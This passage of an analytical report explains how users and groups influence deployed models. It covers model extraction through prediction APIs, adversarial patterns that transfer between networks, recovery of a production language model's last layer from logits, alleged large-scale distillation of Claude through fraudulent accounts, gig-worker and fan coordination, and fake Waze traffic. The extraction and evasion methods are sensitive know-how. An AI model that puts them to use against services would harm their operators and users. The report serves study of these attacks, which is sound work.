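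The size of the group matters more in this case than with the universal pattern. One person can read the code for everyone, but a block from one account does little, so the group needs many accounts to act. The effect also lasts longer than one answer, because a lower reputation score can affect everything the target posts afterwards, even though the ranking model's parameters stay the same.

Code without trained parameters or user data still leaves a group with a lot to guess. Suppose members learn from the code that blocks and reports both lower a score, but not by how much. As in the linear example, they know enough to choose a direction, but not enough to decide whether 100 members should each file a report or block the account, or whether 100 is close to enough. That depends on the weights, the target's current score, and how many other signals the platform receives about her. Members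 also can't be sure that the platform runs the code it published.

### What a group cannot change, afford or keep

The linear example assumed that members could adjust all 1,000 features freely. Freelancers can't honestly change the year they graduated or how long they have had an account. If they control only 200 typical features, the same small changes add 1 point to the score instead of 5, and an applicant who was 3 points short still falls short.

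Other changes are possible but expensive. Suppose an applicant needs 0.5 more points. A certificate adds 0.9 and costs $300, a short course adds 0.4 and costs $80, and four free changes of wording add 0.05 each. Someone who can see the weights will find that the course and the rewording together add 0.6 for $80. Without the weights, she might pay for the certificate to be safe. Here the sizes of the weights matter as well as their signs, because she is choosing how to spend a limited budget. One member can work this out for everyone, but each of them still has to pay the $80. (If the course makes her a better database administrator, the platform has little reason to object.)

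Even an easy and effective change may stop working when the platform replaces the model. Suppose all 1,000 weights in the linear example have the same size and 20% of them flip sign when the platform retrains. The old changes now help on 800 features and hurt on 200, so they add 3 points instead of 5. If half the signs flip, the old changes add nothing.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each universal pattern on the network they had used to compute it and on five others. Their results give an idea of how much less effective a pattern might be on a different network.

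| Network used to compute the pattern | Labels changed on the same network | Labels changed on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

The pattern from VGG-F worked best on its own network, but the one from VGG-19 carried over best, changing more than half of the labels on every network. A group that expects the platform to switch models might therefore prefer the VGG-19 pattern. These networks are old and undefended, and all six had learned the same ImageNet categories, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a pattern would work if the platform replaced its model with a defended one.

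However, a replacement may be closely related to a public model, as with successive versions of Stable Diffusion. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes an earlier attack for this situation, AdvCLIP, in which the attacker can see the public parent model but not the platform's adapted version. *X-Transfer Attacks* itself aims more broadly for a single pattern that works across different pictures, models, kinds of data and tasks. As such patterns improve, a group depends less on the platform publishing each new version.

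## How far can a group get with only a deployed model's outputs?

A group could recover the toy classifier's parameters from full scores with one query per word, and the same approach works on the linear scorer with 1,000 features. With a constant b added, its score is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b

where the x's are the features and the w's are their weights. Members know which features they submitted and which score came back, so each query gives them one equation in 1,001 unknowns. If one member submits an input with every feature set to zero, the score is b. If another sets only the first feature to 1, the score is w₁ + b, and so on. After 1,001 queries the group knows every weight and the constant, and it can plan changes to its inputs as well as if the platform had published the model.

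For 1,000 members, this is about one query each. They can all submit at the same time, because no query depends on the answer to another.

Model extraction means building a working copy of a model from its answers. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tried it on logistic regression, which turns a linear score s into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Anyone who sees p can recover the score, since s = ln(p/(1 − p)). For example, an answer of 80% means a score of ln 4, or about 1.39. On datasets with two classes, they needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy gave the same label as the original on all the inputs they tested. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, a copy would have cost less than ten cents.

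The amount of training data does not change the number of queries needed to copy a model. A linear model with 100 features takes only 101 queries to copy, even if the platform trained it on millions of records.

Users often submit raw entries that the platform converts into features, so they can't set the features directly. Amazon's service, for instance, sorted numbers such as age into bins. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of the bins by varying an entry until the output changed. Including this step, copying a model they had trained on census records in their own account took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents.

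### What makes copying more expensive

A group learns the most from exact scores. If the platform rounds scores to the nearest 0.1, a feature with a weight of 0.03 may seem to have no effect. To detect the effect, members have to find an input whose score is just below a rounding threshold.

Random noise has a similar effect. If the platform adds noise with a typical size of 0.1 to each score, and members want to estimate each weight to within about 0.01, they have to average about 100 answers per feature, or roughly 100,000 in total. They can reduce the number of queries by varying many features at once, but they still need far more than 1,001.

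If the platform returns only labels, members can search for the boundary between two labels. They take one input with each label and test the point halfway between them. Each test halves the remaining gap, so ten tests narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. Once they have enough points on the boundary, they can calculate the weights. Tramèr and colleagues tested a method of this kind, developed by Lowd and Meek, and needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with exact scores. At the same ratio, the scorer with 1,000 features would take about 50,000 queries, or 50 per member.

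The scale of the weights also can't be learned from labels, because doubling every weight and the constant leaves every label the same. This hardly matters to an applicant who only wants a different label, since she still learns which changes help most.

A group that can accept an imperfect copy can save queries by training one on the answers it has so far, querying the platform on the inputs the copy is least certain about, and training again. Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 827 queries this way to make a copy that matched a linear model's labels on over 99% of inputs. But members can no longer submit all their queries at once, because each round depends on earlier answers.

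Nonlinear models are harder to copy even when they return probabilities. The equations no longer have a simple solution, so the group has to search for parameters that fit the answers and may settle on the wrong ones. Tramèr and colleagues copied a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, using different numbers of queries:

| Queries | Agreement on inputs like the training data | Agreement on random inputs |
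|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

The copy made with the fewest queries was noticeably worse on random inputs than on typical ones. This matters to a group that wants to alter its inputs, because altered inputs may not resemble the training data. And if a copy takes one or more queries per parameter, the method is infeasible for a model with billions of parameters.

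The details of a service can matter as much as the type of model. A decision tree uses a series of simple tests to sort inputs into groups called leaves. BigML's service returned a confidence value that often differed between leaves, so users could tell when changing an input had moved it to another leaf. Tramèr and colleagues used this to copy a tree with 26 leaves in 1,722 queries. BigML also answered queries with some entries left blank, which reduced the number needed to 1,150.

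### Changing an answer without copying the model

Members who only want a different label for a particular input need to know which changes to that input would help, but they don't need a copy of the whole model.

If the platform returns scores, the group can use them to estimate the gradient. One way is to change one feature at a time. For a picture with 1,000 pixels, this takes 1,001 queries per gradient, or about 20,000 for an attack of 20 steps. The group can use fewer queries by changing all the pixels at once in a random pattern and comparing the scores. One comparison gives little information, but the average over many patterns points roughly along the gradient. A rough direction is often good enough, which helps explain why recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

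If the platform returns only labels, members can follow the decision boundary. They start from an input that already has the label they want, such as another member's picture, and blend it with the applicant's picture until the label is about to change. They then make small random changes and check which ones keep the label, which shows which way the boundary runs. Next, they move along the boundary to a picture closer to the applicant's and repeat. A large group helps because somebody in it probably has a good starting picture.

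Members can also design the change on a surrogate model without querying the deployed one, since patterns computed on one network often work on others. A few queries still help, because members can test several candidates and submit one that works. If each candidate had an independent 40% chance of working, at least one of three would work 78% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because when one candidate fails on a picture, the next is likely to fail too.

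Whether copying the model is worthwhile depends on how many members want something from it. Tramèr and colleagues give an example using a model that recognises the faces of 40 people. Fredrikson and colleagues had reconstructed faces from this model by searching for the picture it most confidently assigned to a given person. With only query access, this took about 20,600 queries per face, or around 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues instead used 41,216 queries to make a close copy of the model, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy on their own computer.

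For one face, the direct attack takes fewer queries than copying the model. For two, both take about the same number, and each further face adds 20,600 queries to the direct attack but none to the copying. The same reasoning applies to a group whose members each want a different label for their own input. If a direct attack took 1,000 queries per member, 1,000 members would need a million queries, but they could copy a linear scorer from labels alone with about 50,000.

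### When a surrogate isn't close enough

A group that works on a surrogate without querying the platform depends on how well it guesses how the platform built its model. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, measured the effect of guessing wrong. A Bayesian predictive model uses a probability distribution over possible parameters instead of a single set. The platform starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each set of parameters is before training, and updates it with the training data. Predictions average over the resulting distribution, so the model can output both an expected value and a measure of uncertainty, and an attacker might want to change either.

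In a simple test on synthetic data with two features, the white-box attackers knew the model completely. The grey-box attackers knew what type of model it was, but had to use a different dataset from the same source and a prior that favoured smaller weights. Both could move an input by up to a fixed distance, called the attack's intensity.

When the goal was to raise the prediction to a chosen value, the two did about equally well up to an intensity of 0.3. Beyond that, the grey-box attackers did much worse. When the goal was to quadruple the model's variance without changing its prediction, the grey-box attackers failed at every intensity.

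Arce and colleagues don't explain these failures in detail, but their formulas suggest a cause. The model's prediction is m·x, where x is the input and m contains the average weights. At a low intensity the target is out of reach, so the best attack moves the input as far as possible in the direction of m. A rough estimate of m is enough to find that direction. The white-box attackers could reach the target at an intensity of about 0.3. At that intensity and above, attackers also have to know how far to move the input.

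Suppose attackers want to raise a prediction by 4, and the only feature they can change has a weight of 2. They need to raise the feature by 2. If their surrogate gives the feature a weight of 1.6, they will raise the feature by 2.5, and the prediction will go up by 5. But if they can't change the feature by more than 1, they will raise it by 1 with either weight, and the prediction will go up by 2.

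Changing the uncertainty requires different knowledge. When the platform knows how noisy the outcomes are, the variance of a prediction is

xᵀΛ⁻¹x + σ²

σ² is the noise in the outcomes, which doesn't depend on the input. The other term is the model's uncertainty about its own parameters, and Λ combines the prior with the training data. This term is small for inputs that resemble the platform's data and grows as the input moves away from them. To increase it, attackers need to know where the platform has little data, and a different dataset can be sparse in different places. They also have to keep m·x constant, so an error in m spoils the attack as well.

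This goal was difficult even with full knowledge. The first term nearly disappears with a large training set, so Arce and colleagues reduced the data to ten records for the white-box test. Even with ten records, an intensity of 1 wasn't enough to reach the target for the input they examined.

In other tests, missing knowledge weakened the attacks less. Arce and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the quality of white wine from 11 chemical measurements, and the attackers altered the measurements to make the model predict a quality of 3. At an intensity of 0.5, attackers who had the data but guessed the wrong architecture did almost as well as white-box attackers. Those who knew only the seven most informative measurements typically missed the target by 0.43, those with a third of the training data by 0.73, and those who knew only the seven least informative measurements by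 1.36.

Good data therefore mattered more than knowing the architecture. Schwarzschild and colleagues' poisoning tests suggest that the opposite may be true of image classifiers. For models with a few well-understood features, a group can probably do a lot with pooled records. If it can also see some of the platform's outputs, it can correct its guesses. Arce and colleagues suggest that attackers keep several candidate models and give more weight to those that match the outputs they observe.

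### Recovering one layer of a language model

Early model extraction methods don't scale to large language models, which have far too many parameters and take words as inputs, which can't be changed by small amounts the way numerical features can. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to recover only the last layer.

A language model turns its input into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W to produce one score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next. The vocabulary is much larger than h. In the LLaMA family, for instance, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and h is between 4,096 and 8,192.

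This difference reveals the size of the hidden state. Suppose a model has five tokens and h = 2. Every list of five scores it produces is a mixture of the same two lists, in different proportions. After two queries with different prompts, anyone can normally write every later list as a combination of the first two. In a real model, new lists stop being independent of the earlier ones after h queries, so counting the independent lists gives h. The lists also reveal W, but only up to an unknown transformation, because many pairs of matrix and hidden state produce the same scores.

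The services that Carlini and colleagues examined didn't return all the scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers could recover all the scores, a few at a time, by pushing different tokens into the top five. They also worked out what the attack would require if a service returned less. In each case below, users can still adjust the scores of chosen tokens.

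| What the service returns | Queries per recovered score | Precision of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the top five tokens | 0.25 | 23 bits |
| Log-probability of the top token | 1.0 | 6.1 bits |
| The chosen token only | 3.7 | 18 bits |

Hiding the probabilities made the attack about 15 times as expensive without preventing it.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also found the size of the hidden state in two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full last layer of these two would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't do it. OpenAI confirmed the sizes were right. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

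A group that wants different answers from a model would gain little from knowing its last layer, which is a small part of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing this layer and no obvious way to recover the ones before it. They did show that a service can leak exact information about a large model's parameters through features that seem harmless.

### Copying abilities through many accounts

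Carlini and colleagues distinguish copies that behave like the original on every input from copies that only perform as well on some kind of task. Making the second kind doesn't require any of the original's parameters. A developer can collect a model's answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

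In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had gone through services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with ordinary customers' requests.

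In a later letter to US lawmakers, reported by Lawfare, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity up to August, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the report's figures for each company. The table combines the February and September accusations. The letter's figure for Alibaba overlaps with the September figure, so the two can't be added together.

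| Company | When Anthropic reported it | Exchanges | What the company allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions that avoid censored content |
| Moonshot | February | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | February | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
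| Alibaba | September | over 151 million, May to July | Claude's written reasoning, as training data for the Qwen models |
| Moonshot | September | over 23 million, May to July | Claude's written reasoning |
| DeepSeek | September | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Answers to its own customers' requests |
| Zhipu | September | over 3.4 million, June and July | Claude's written reasoning, as training data for the GLM models |

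A company that buys access to thousands of accounts can do alone what would otherwise take thousands of cooperating users, and the accounts in these cases don't correspond to people who had agreed on a goal. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly forwarded nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. If the accusations are right, these customers unknowingly supplied realistic questions and shared whatever was in them. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, requests that came through DeepSeek included working credentials for a Russian government database.

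OpenAI and Google made similar accusations in February, but with less public detail. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) describes a memo to a US House committee in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of using "obfuscated" distillation to "free-ride" on its investments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* noted at the time that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, hadn't explained its accusations in detail. On 8 September, the FBI and two other US agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically extracted capabilities from American models since 2024. The models included Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

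Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June accusation for the Chinese newspaper Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba hadn't responded to a request for comment by then. They quote Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic also accused in September. He called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is common, but objects to the fake accounts and the lack of permission. Some coverage also questioned Anthropic's own record. Fortune (2026) noted alongside the February accusation that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

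The exchange counts and most of the attribution come from Anthropic. In its February post, Anthropic says it identified the companies through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms, but it doesn't publish the underlying records. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and cites the campaigns as a reason for tighter export controls on chips. The US agencies' statement gives the general accusation some support but doesn't confirm the individual figures.

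Even if every figure is correct, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the companies gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's contribution to China's AI sector. Measuring the gain would require comparing a model trained with Claude's answers to the same model trained without them.

A successful distillation campaign would not give anyone Claude's parameters. A distilled model has its own parameters, often a different architecture, and gradients that may differ from the original's even where the answers agree. A group can still use it as a surrogate to design inputs for the original, and it might work better than a model that never learned from the original's answers. The accused companies wanted a product that could compete with Claude, which only requires agreement on useful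 tasks. But a group that wants to change the original's answers also needs the two models to agree on the altered inputs.

Both kinds of copy go out of date when the platform releases a new model. Anthropic says that when it released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

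## How do workers, fans and other users act on deployed systems they cannot inspect?

Many deployed systems compute one result from what many people are doing at that moment, whereas a résumé classifier judges each résumé separately. A ride-hailing app raises its prices when too few drivers are free, a navigation app works out traffic speeds from its users' phones, and a trending list depends on recent posts and replies. In such systems, a group's size matters on the deployment route too, as it does with coordinated blocking on Twitter, and the result can change within minutes without retraining.

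*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) collects 30 cases of groups acting on systems they cannot inspect. In one, Uber drivers log out of the app together so that it registers a shortage and raises the price, then log back in. If an app multiplied its normal fare by the number of waiting passengers per free driver, 100 of each would give the normal fare. One driver logging out would raise it by 1%, and 30 logging out would raise it by 43%. Once the 30 return, the ratio is back to normal, so they profit only if the app is slow to update its prices. The 70 drivers who stayed logged in get the higher fare without taking part.

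Most of these groups have less than black-box access. Drivers see only the offers the app sends them, and they can lose a job by testing a theory about how the app works.

### Refusing low-paid deliveries

DoorDash, a US food delivery platform, pays its couriers per delivery, and they cover their own fuel and car repairs. According to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021), two couriers in Pennsylvania, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, noticed that when one courier declined an order, the app offered it to another for slightly more. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow, which urges members to refuse any delivery that pays less than $7. By April 2021 it had 40,000 members.

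A courier who declines an order usually raises the pay of whoever takes it next, so declining helps her only if many others do it too. Sigg and colleagues modeled when declining helps. In their model, the app offers each new order to a random idle courier. Couriers in the coordinated group decline any offer below $7, and the rest accept every offer. After each refusal, the app adds 25 cents and again offers the order to a random idle courier, possibly the one who just declined. A courier who accepts is busy for 30 minutes. One order arrives every minute, pay starts at $4, and each delivery costs the courier $3.60 in driving expenses. The researchers took most of these figures from couriers' reports and other public sources, but had to guess the number of orders.

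It takes 12 refusals to raise an order from $4 to $7, so a member gets an order only if the app offers it to members 13 times in a row. If q is the share of members among idle couriers, the probability of this is q¹³, which is about 1 in 8,000 when q is 50% and about 1 in 4 when q is 90%. Members' share of idle couriers is higher than their share of all couriers, because non-members take most of the orders and are out delivering them.

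With one order a minute and 30 minutes per delivery, 30 couriers are enough to deliver every order. With no more than 30, at most one is idle at any moment, so a member can decline the same order 12 times and then take it for $7. If there are more, another courier may take the order first. The table applies the model's equations to a large market, where chance fluctuations even out. Pay is per hour after expenses, and the columns for members and non-members assume that half the couriers have joined.

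| Couriers for each one needed | Pay if nobody declines | Pay of members | Pay of non-members | Group size above which joining pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.80 | $6.80 | $0.80 | any |
| 1.2 | $0.70 | $4.70 | $3.30 | about 23% of couriers |
| 1.5 | $0.50 | $2.70 | $3.00 | about 58% of couriers |
| 2 | $0.40 | $1.00 | $2.40 | never pays |

Sigg and colleagues prove that the average courier always earns more when some couriers decline orders. But as the number of spare couriers grows, the benefit shifts to couriers outside the group, who accept orders that its members have made more valuable. Platforms often have many spare workers. Sigg and colleagues cite a study that found between 200 and 650 ride-hailing drivers competing for fewer than 75 jobs in a large Asian city.

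Members could reduce the surplus by working in shifts. Suppose 60 couriers, 48 of them members, compete where 30 are needed. If the members split into two equal shifts, 24 of them work alongside the 12 non-members, leaving 36 couriers where 30 are needed. Members would then be two-thirds of the active couriers, above the 23% at which joining benefits a courier. Working in shifts takes more organising than declining orders, because members have to agree on when to work.

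Some of the model's assumptions favor couriers more than a real market would. The app keeps raising its offer, no customer cancels, and the number of couriers stays fixed, although higher pay would probably attract more. Another simplification works against them. When the researchers had the app consider only ten idle couriers for each order, as it might if it searched only nearby, smaller groups were enough to make joining worthwhile.

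### What #DeclineNow did to pay

Members say the campaign has raised pay across the country, but Bloomberg News found no reliable way to measure its effect. The figures most often cited come from a test by a drivers' Facebook page, reported in Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay*. In it, drivers who accepted every order earned $12.41 an hour before expenses, and those who declined selectively earned $21.15.

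Sigg and colleagues cite this test as evidence that the strategy works. It suggests that couriers can earn more by waiting for the best orders, but that would be true even if DoorDash never raised an offer. Measuring the campaign's own effect would require comparing offers for similar orders in places with many members and places with few, ideally from before the campaign as well.

There is slightly better evidence that refusing orders raises offers. In 2023 James Farrar, who campaigns for gig workers in Britain, reported that he had refused a Deliveroo order for 90 minutes while the offer rose from £6.04 to £9.20. This 52% increase was for a single order, and he may have earned nothing else while he waited.

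DoorDash has made it harder for couriers to be selective. It shows them only part of a large tip until they accept the order, which it attributed to drivers repeatedly declining deliveries, according to KQED's *Why Some DoorDash Drivers Are on Strike*. It also rewards couriers who accept at least 70% of offers. Veena Dubal, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg News, points out that bonuses bring in new drivers who don't know about the campaign. Drivers later told KQED that the lowest base pay had dropped from $3 to $2. That drop is hard to reconcile with a general rise in pay, though #DeclineNow may still have kept pay from falling further.

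The group's moderators suspended members who questioned the $7 rule. One former moderator said she had suspended hundreds of people because the plan only works if everyone follows it. Dubal agrees that people rarely stick to such plans without a penalty for breaking them. But suspensions also silence the members most likely to notice when the rule is wrong. Amy Lee, a driver near Dallas, reasonably objected to a single national minimum because pay rates and expenses differ between regions.

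### Testing a new pay formula

Couriers who want to influence a pay system first need some idea of how it works. *Supporting Gig Worker Needs and Advancing Policy Through Worker-Centered Data-Sharing* (2024) quotes a worker who suspected that a platform's pricing and fees would "on average" never let anyone make more than $36 an hour, and who had no way to check. A group that pooled its pay records could refute this belief by finding a few workers who averaged $40 an hour over several months. If nobody in the group earned more than $36, that would hardly confirm a ceiling, since the work might simply pay badly.

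Workers at Shipt, a grocery delivery company owned by Target, had an easier question to answer because they knew the old pay formula, which was $5 per order plus 7.5% of the value of the groceries. In 2020 Shipt began introducing a new formula that it said accounted for effort, including driving distance and shopping time, but workers couldn't check how it calculated their pay. Many believed they were earning less.

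Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, describe how the workers tested this. Organisers had been collecting screenshots of pay histories and typing the figures into a spreadsheet. Calacci built a text-message service that read the screenshots automatically and told each worker how her pay compared with what she would have earned under the old formula. By October 2020, 201 workers had sent in records of 5,684 orders. Removing doubtful entries and workers with fewer than ten orders left 5,271 orders from 140 workers.

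They calculated what each order would have paid under the old formula and compared that with the actual pay. For instance, an order worth $187.55 would have paid $19.07, so a payment of $14.00 meant that Shipt had used the new formula and the worker had lost $5.07. This design is strong because it compares two payments for the same order and worker, so differences between workers, cities or seasons can't distort the result.

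The new formula paid the average worker $0.57 more per order, but 41% of the workers earned less than they would have under the old one, and half of those lost at least 10%. The same people tended to lose week after week, so the losses weren't just bad luck with particular orders. Shipt had said that average base pay stayed consistent overall. Noor points out in *Shipt's 'Effort-Based' Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows* that the findings are compatible with this, since an average can stay the same or rise while many people lose.

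The result for these 140 people is more reliable than any conclusion about Shipt's whole workforce of about 200,000. Organisers recruited participants through workers' forums and word of mouth, and workers who suspected a pay cut had more reason to send in their records. The software also sometimes misread payments, for example reading $16 as $6, which would look like a large cut. The researchers removed entries whose figures didn't add up, but they may have missed some errors.

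Earlier versions of the analysis also found 41%, using data from 94 workers in MIT Media Lab's *Bargaining with the Algorithm* and 213 in *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*. The data came from the same collection effort, so the agreement adds little evidence for that figure.

The workers learned how the new formula changed their pay, but not what the formula was. Calacci and Pentland found no link between pay cuts and the state where someone worked. The screenshots didn't include driving distances or shopping times, which a worker would have needed to choose better-paid orders. The group also needed someone who could write the software and analyse the data. Calacci and Pentland consider this dependence a major weakness, because no workers' group had yet used the tool without researchers.

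### What fans believe about rankings

Fans of pop singers coordinate on a much larger scale, with less information. For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 43 organisers from 12 Chinese fan clubs for two years, joined their discussions, and interviewed them and 15 ordinary fans. Each club had between 100,000 and more than a million followers. The organisers estimated that about 10% of followers took part in simple daily tasks, such as liking and sharing posts, but only 3% to 5% took part in more complicated ones.

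Fan club organisers first collect the instructions that other clubs have published. They try these out, check whether their singer's posts and comments rank higher, and write simplified instructions for their own members. They sometimes get inside information too. An employee of Sina, the company that runs the social network Weibo, told one organiser which posts within a topic do most to get it onto the trending list. Her club followed the tip, the topic trended for about two hours, and she announced that the new instructions worked.

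One success is weak evidence that a tip works. Suppose a topic has a 40% chance of trending whenever the club makes a big effort, whether or not it follows the tip. Then a worthless tip would appear to work 40% of the time. Five successes in a row would be much more convincing, since they would happen by luck only about 1% of the time. The club could learn even more by promoting similar topics with and without the tip.

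Some beliefs had already failed such a comparison. According to one rumour, a video needs 100,000 plays within 24 hours to make the trending list on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. Fans had seen some videos make the list with fewer plays and others fail to with more. The number of plays may still matter, but reaching the supposed threshold was neither necessary nor sufficient. The organiser who described this said fans could only keep experimenting blindly.

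Some fan clubs told members to reply to one another's Weibo comments in long chains, while others banned the practice. Organisers said Weibo ranked these comments higher if they came from paying users who regularly followed the account, and pushed other users' comments to the bottom as possible bot activity. Smaller clubs could limit the task to members who qualified, but larger ones couldn't control who joined in, so they told everyone to avoid it. If the organisers are right about Weibo's rule, having more supporters made this tactic harder to use.

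Organisers also have reasons to overstate what they know. They need to convince sceptical fans that hours of repetitive clicking will help, and they do this partly through guilt. Some clubs favour active members when handing out benefits such as priority access to concert tickets. An organiser who admitted that nobody knew whether a task worked would probably recruit fewer fans for it.

Xiao and colleagues had no data from inside the platforms, so their study is good evidence of what fans believe and do but much weaker evidence of how the algorithms respond. The researchers were also involved in the organising they studied, since organisers sometimes adopted their suggestions and one of the researchers is an organiser herself.

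The platforms' reactions are better evidence that fans had some influence. In December 2020 Weibo moved entertainment topics to a separate trending list after fans repeatedly pushed them onto the main one. In 2023 the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays, which fans had used to raise singers' chart positions. A company has little reason to change a ranking to stop a tactic that has no effect. But we can't tell from these changes how much each tactic contributed, or whether most of what the fans did was wasted.

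### Fake traffic jams

A navigation app has to trust reports from phones, which it can't easily check. In *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2015), Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues at the Technion in Israel tested this on Waze, which had over 50 million users. They created many fake drivers that sent false locations.

The influence of such reports depends on how many real drivers are on the same road. If an app simply averages speeds, twelve fake cars moving at 5 km/h among four real ones moving at 60 km/h lower the average to about 19 km/h. The same twelve among 200 real cars lower it only to about 57 km/h. As with influence through training data, one person with enough convincing fake accounts can have the same effect as a group.

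Ben Sinai and colleagues report that they could create fake jams on Waze and "dramatically influence routing decisions". Their slides include a demonstration in which the app's navigation changed. The researchers also say they "taught" Waze that cars could drive at 70 km/h on the Technion campus, so false reports may affect the speeds the app stores as well as its estimate of current traffic.

NoCamels' *Technion Students Carry Out Successful Traffic Jam Cyber Attack on Waze* (2014) reported that the jam lasted for hours and forced thousands of drivers off their regular routes. In their summary of the work, the researchers claim only that they changed what the app displayed and recommended. They demonstrated that change, but not how many drivers it diverted. Drivers may ignore a suggestion or not use Waze at all, so measuring the diversion would require comparing records of the routes they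 actually drove with those from an ordinary day.

### Rules that change and failures nobody reports

Even a careful group can reach a false conclusion if the platform changes the system while the group is collecting data. Shipt introduced its new pay formula at different times for different workers, in no order that Calacci and Pentland could detect. Some workers were already receiving the new pay in February 2020, and others still received the old pay in mid-October. Two workers comparing their pay in July could therefore have correctly described different rules.

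The Shipt workers could separate the two kinds of payment because they knew the old formula. Fans and couriers usually have no known formula to compare against. Suppose a platform cuts its commission from 7.5% to 5% without telling anyone, and a group pools equal amounts of data from before and after the change. The group may conclude that the rate is 6.25%, which the platform never paid. Adding members would reduce the random error in this estimate but would not correct it. Recording the date of each observation helps, unless the platform switches people over one at a time.

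Published cases also overstate how often such campaigns work. Sigg and colleagues found their 30 cases by searching forums, news reports and research, where tricks that seem to work are more likely to appear than ones people tried and abandoned. If 200 groups tried a useless trick and each had a 5% chance of getting the result it wanted by luck, about ten would have a success to report. Dubal, who has watched many drivers try to outwit the apps, told Bloomberg News that they are "always really disappointed in the end".

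Petition sites record failed campaigns as well as successful ones, so they show how much a list of well-known victories can leave out. According to research cited by Xiao and colleagues, over 99% of Change.org petitions for better privacy protection never reached "victory" status. Petitions are a different kind of campaign, so this figure is weak evidence of the odds of changing an algorithm's results.

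## How do the effects of the two routes differ, and where do the routes meet?

Couriers who decline an order together can see the offer rise within minutes, whereas freelancers who insert a dash in their résumés see no effect until the platform retrains. The table compares the two routes for the résumé classifier, using the dash that Hardt and colleagues tested and a single résumé that an applicant has reworded to get a particular label.

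| | Planted dash (training route) | Reworded résumé (deployment route) |
|---|---|---|
| How long does the effect last? | Until the platform retrains on data without the dash | Until the platform scores the résumé again with a different model |
| Whom does it reach? | Anyone who puts the dash in a résumé | The applicant who sends it |
| How many people does it take? | Fewer than 125 in 25,000, if members can change labels | One |
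| How soon does the group see a result? | After the next training run | As soon as the model answers |
| How can the platform undo it? | Remove the altered résumés and retrain, or delete the dash from new résumés | Correct one label |

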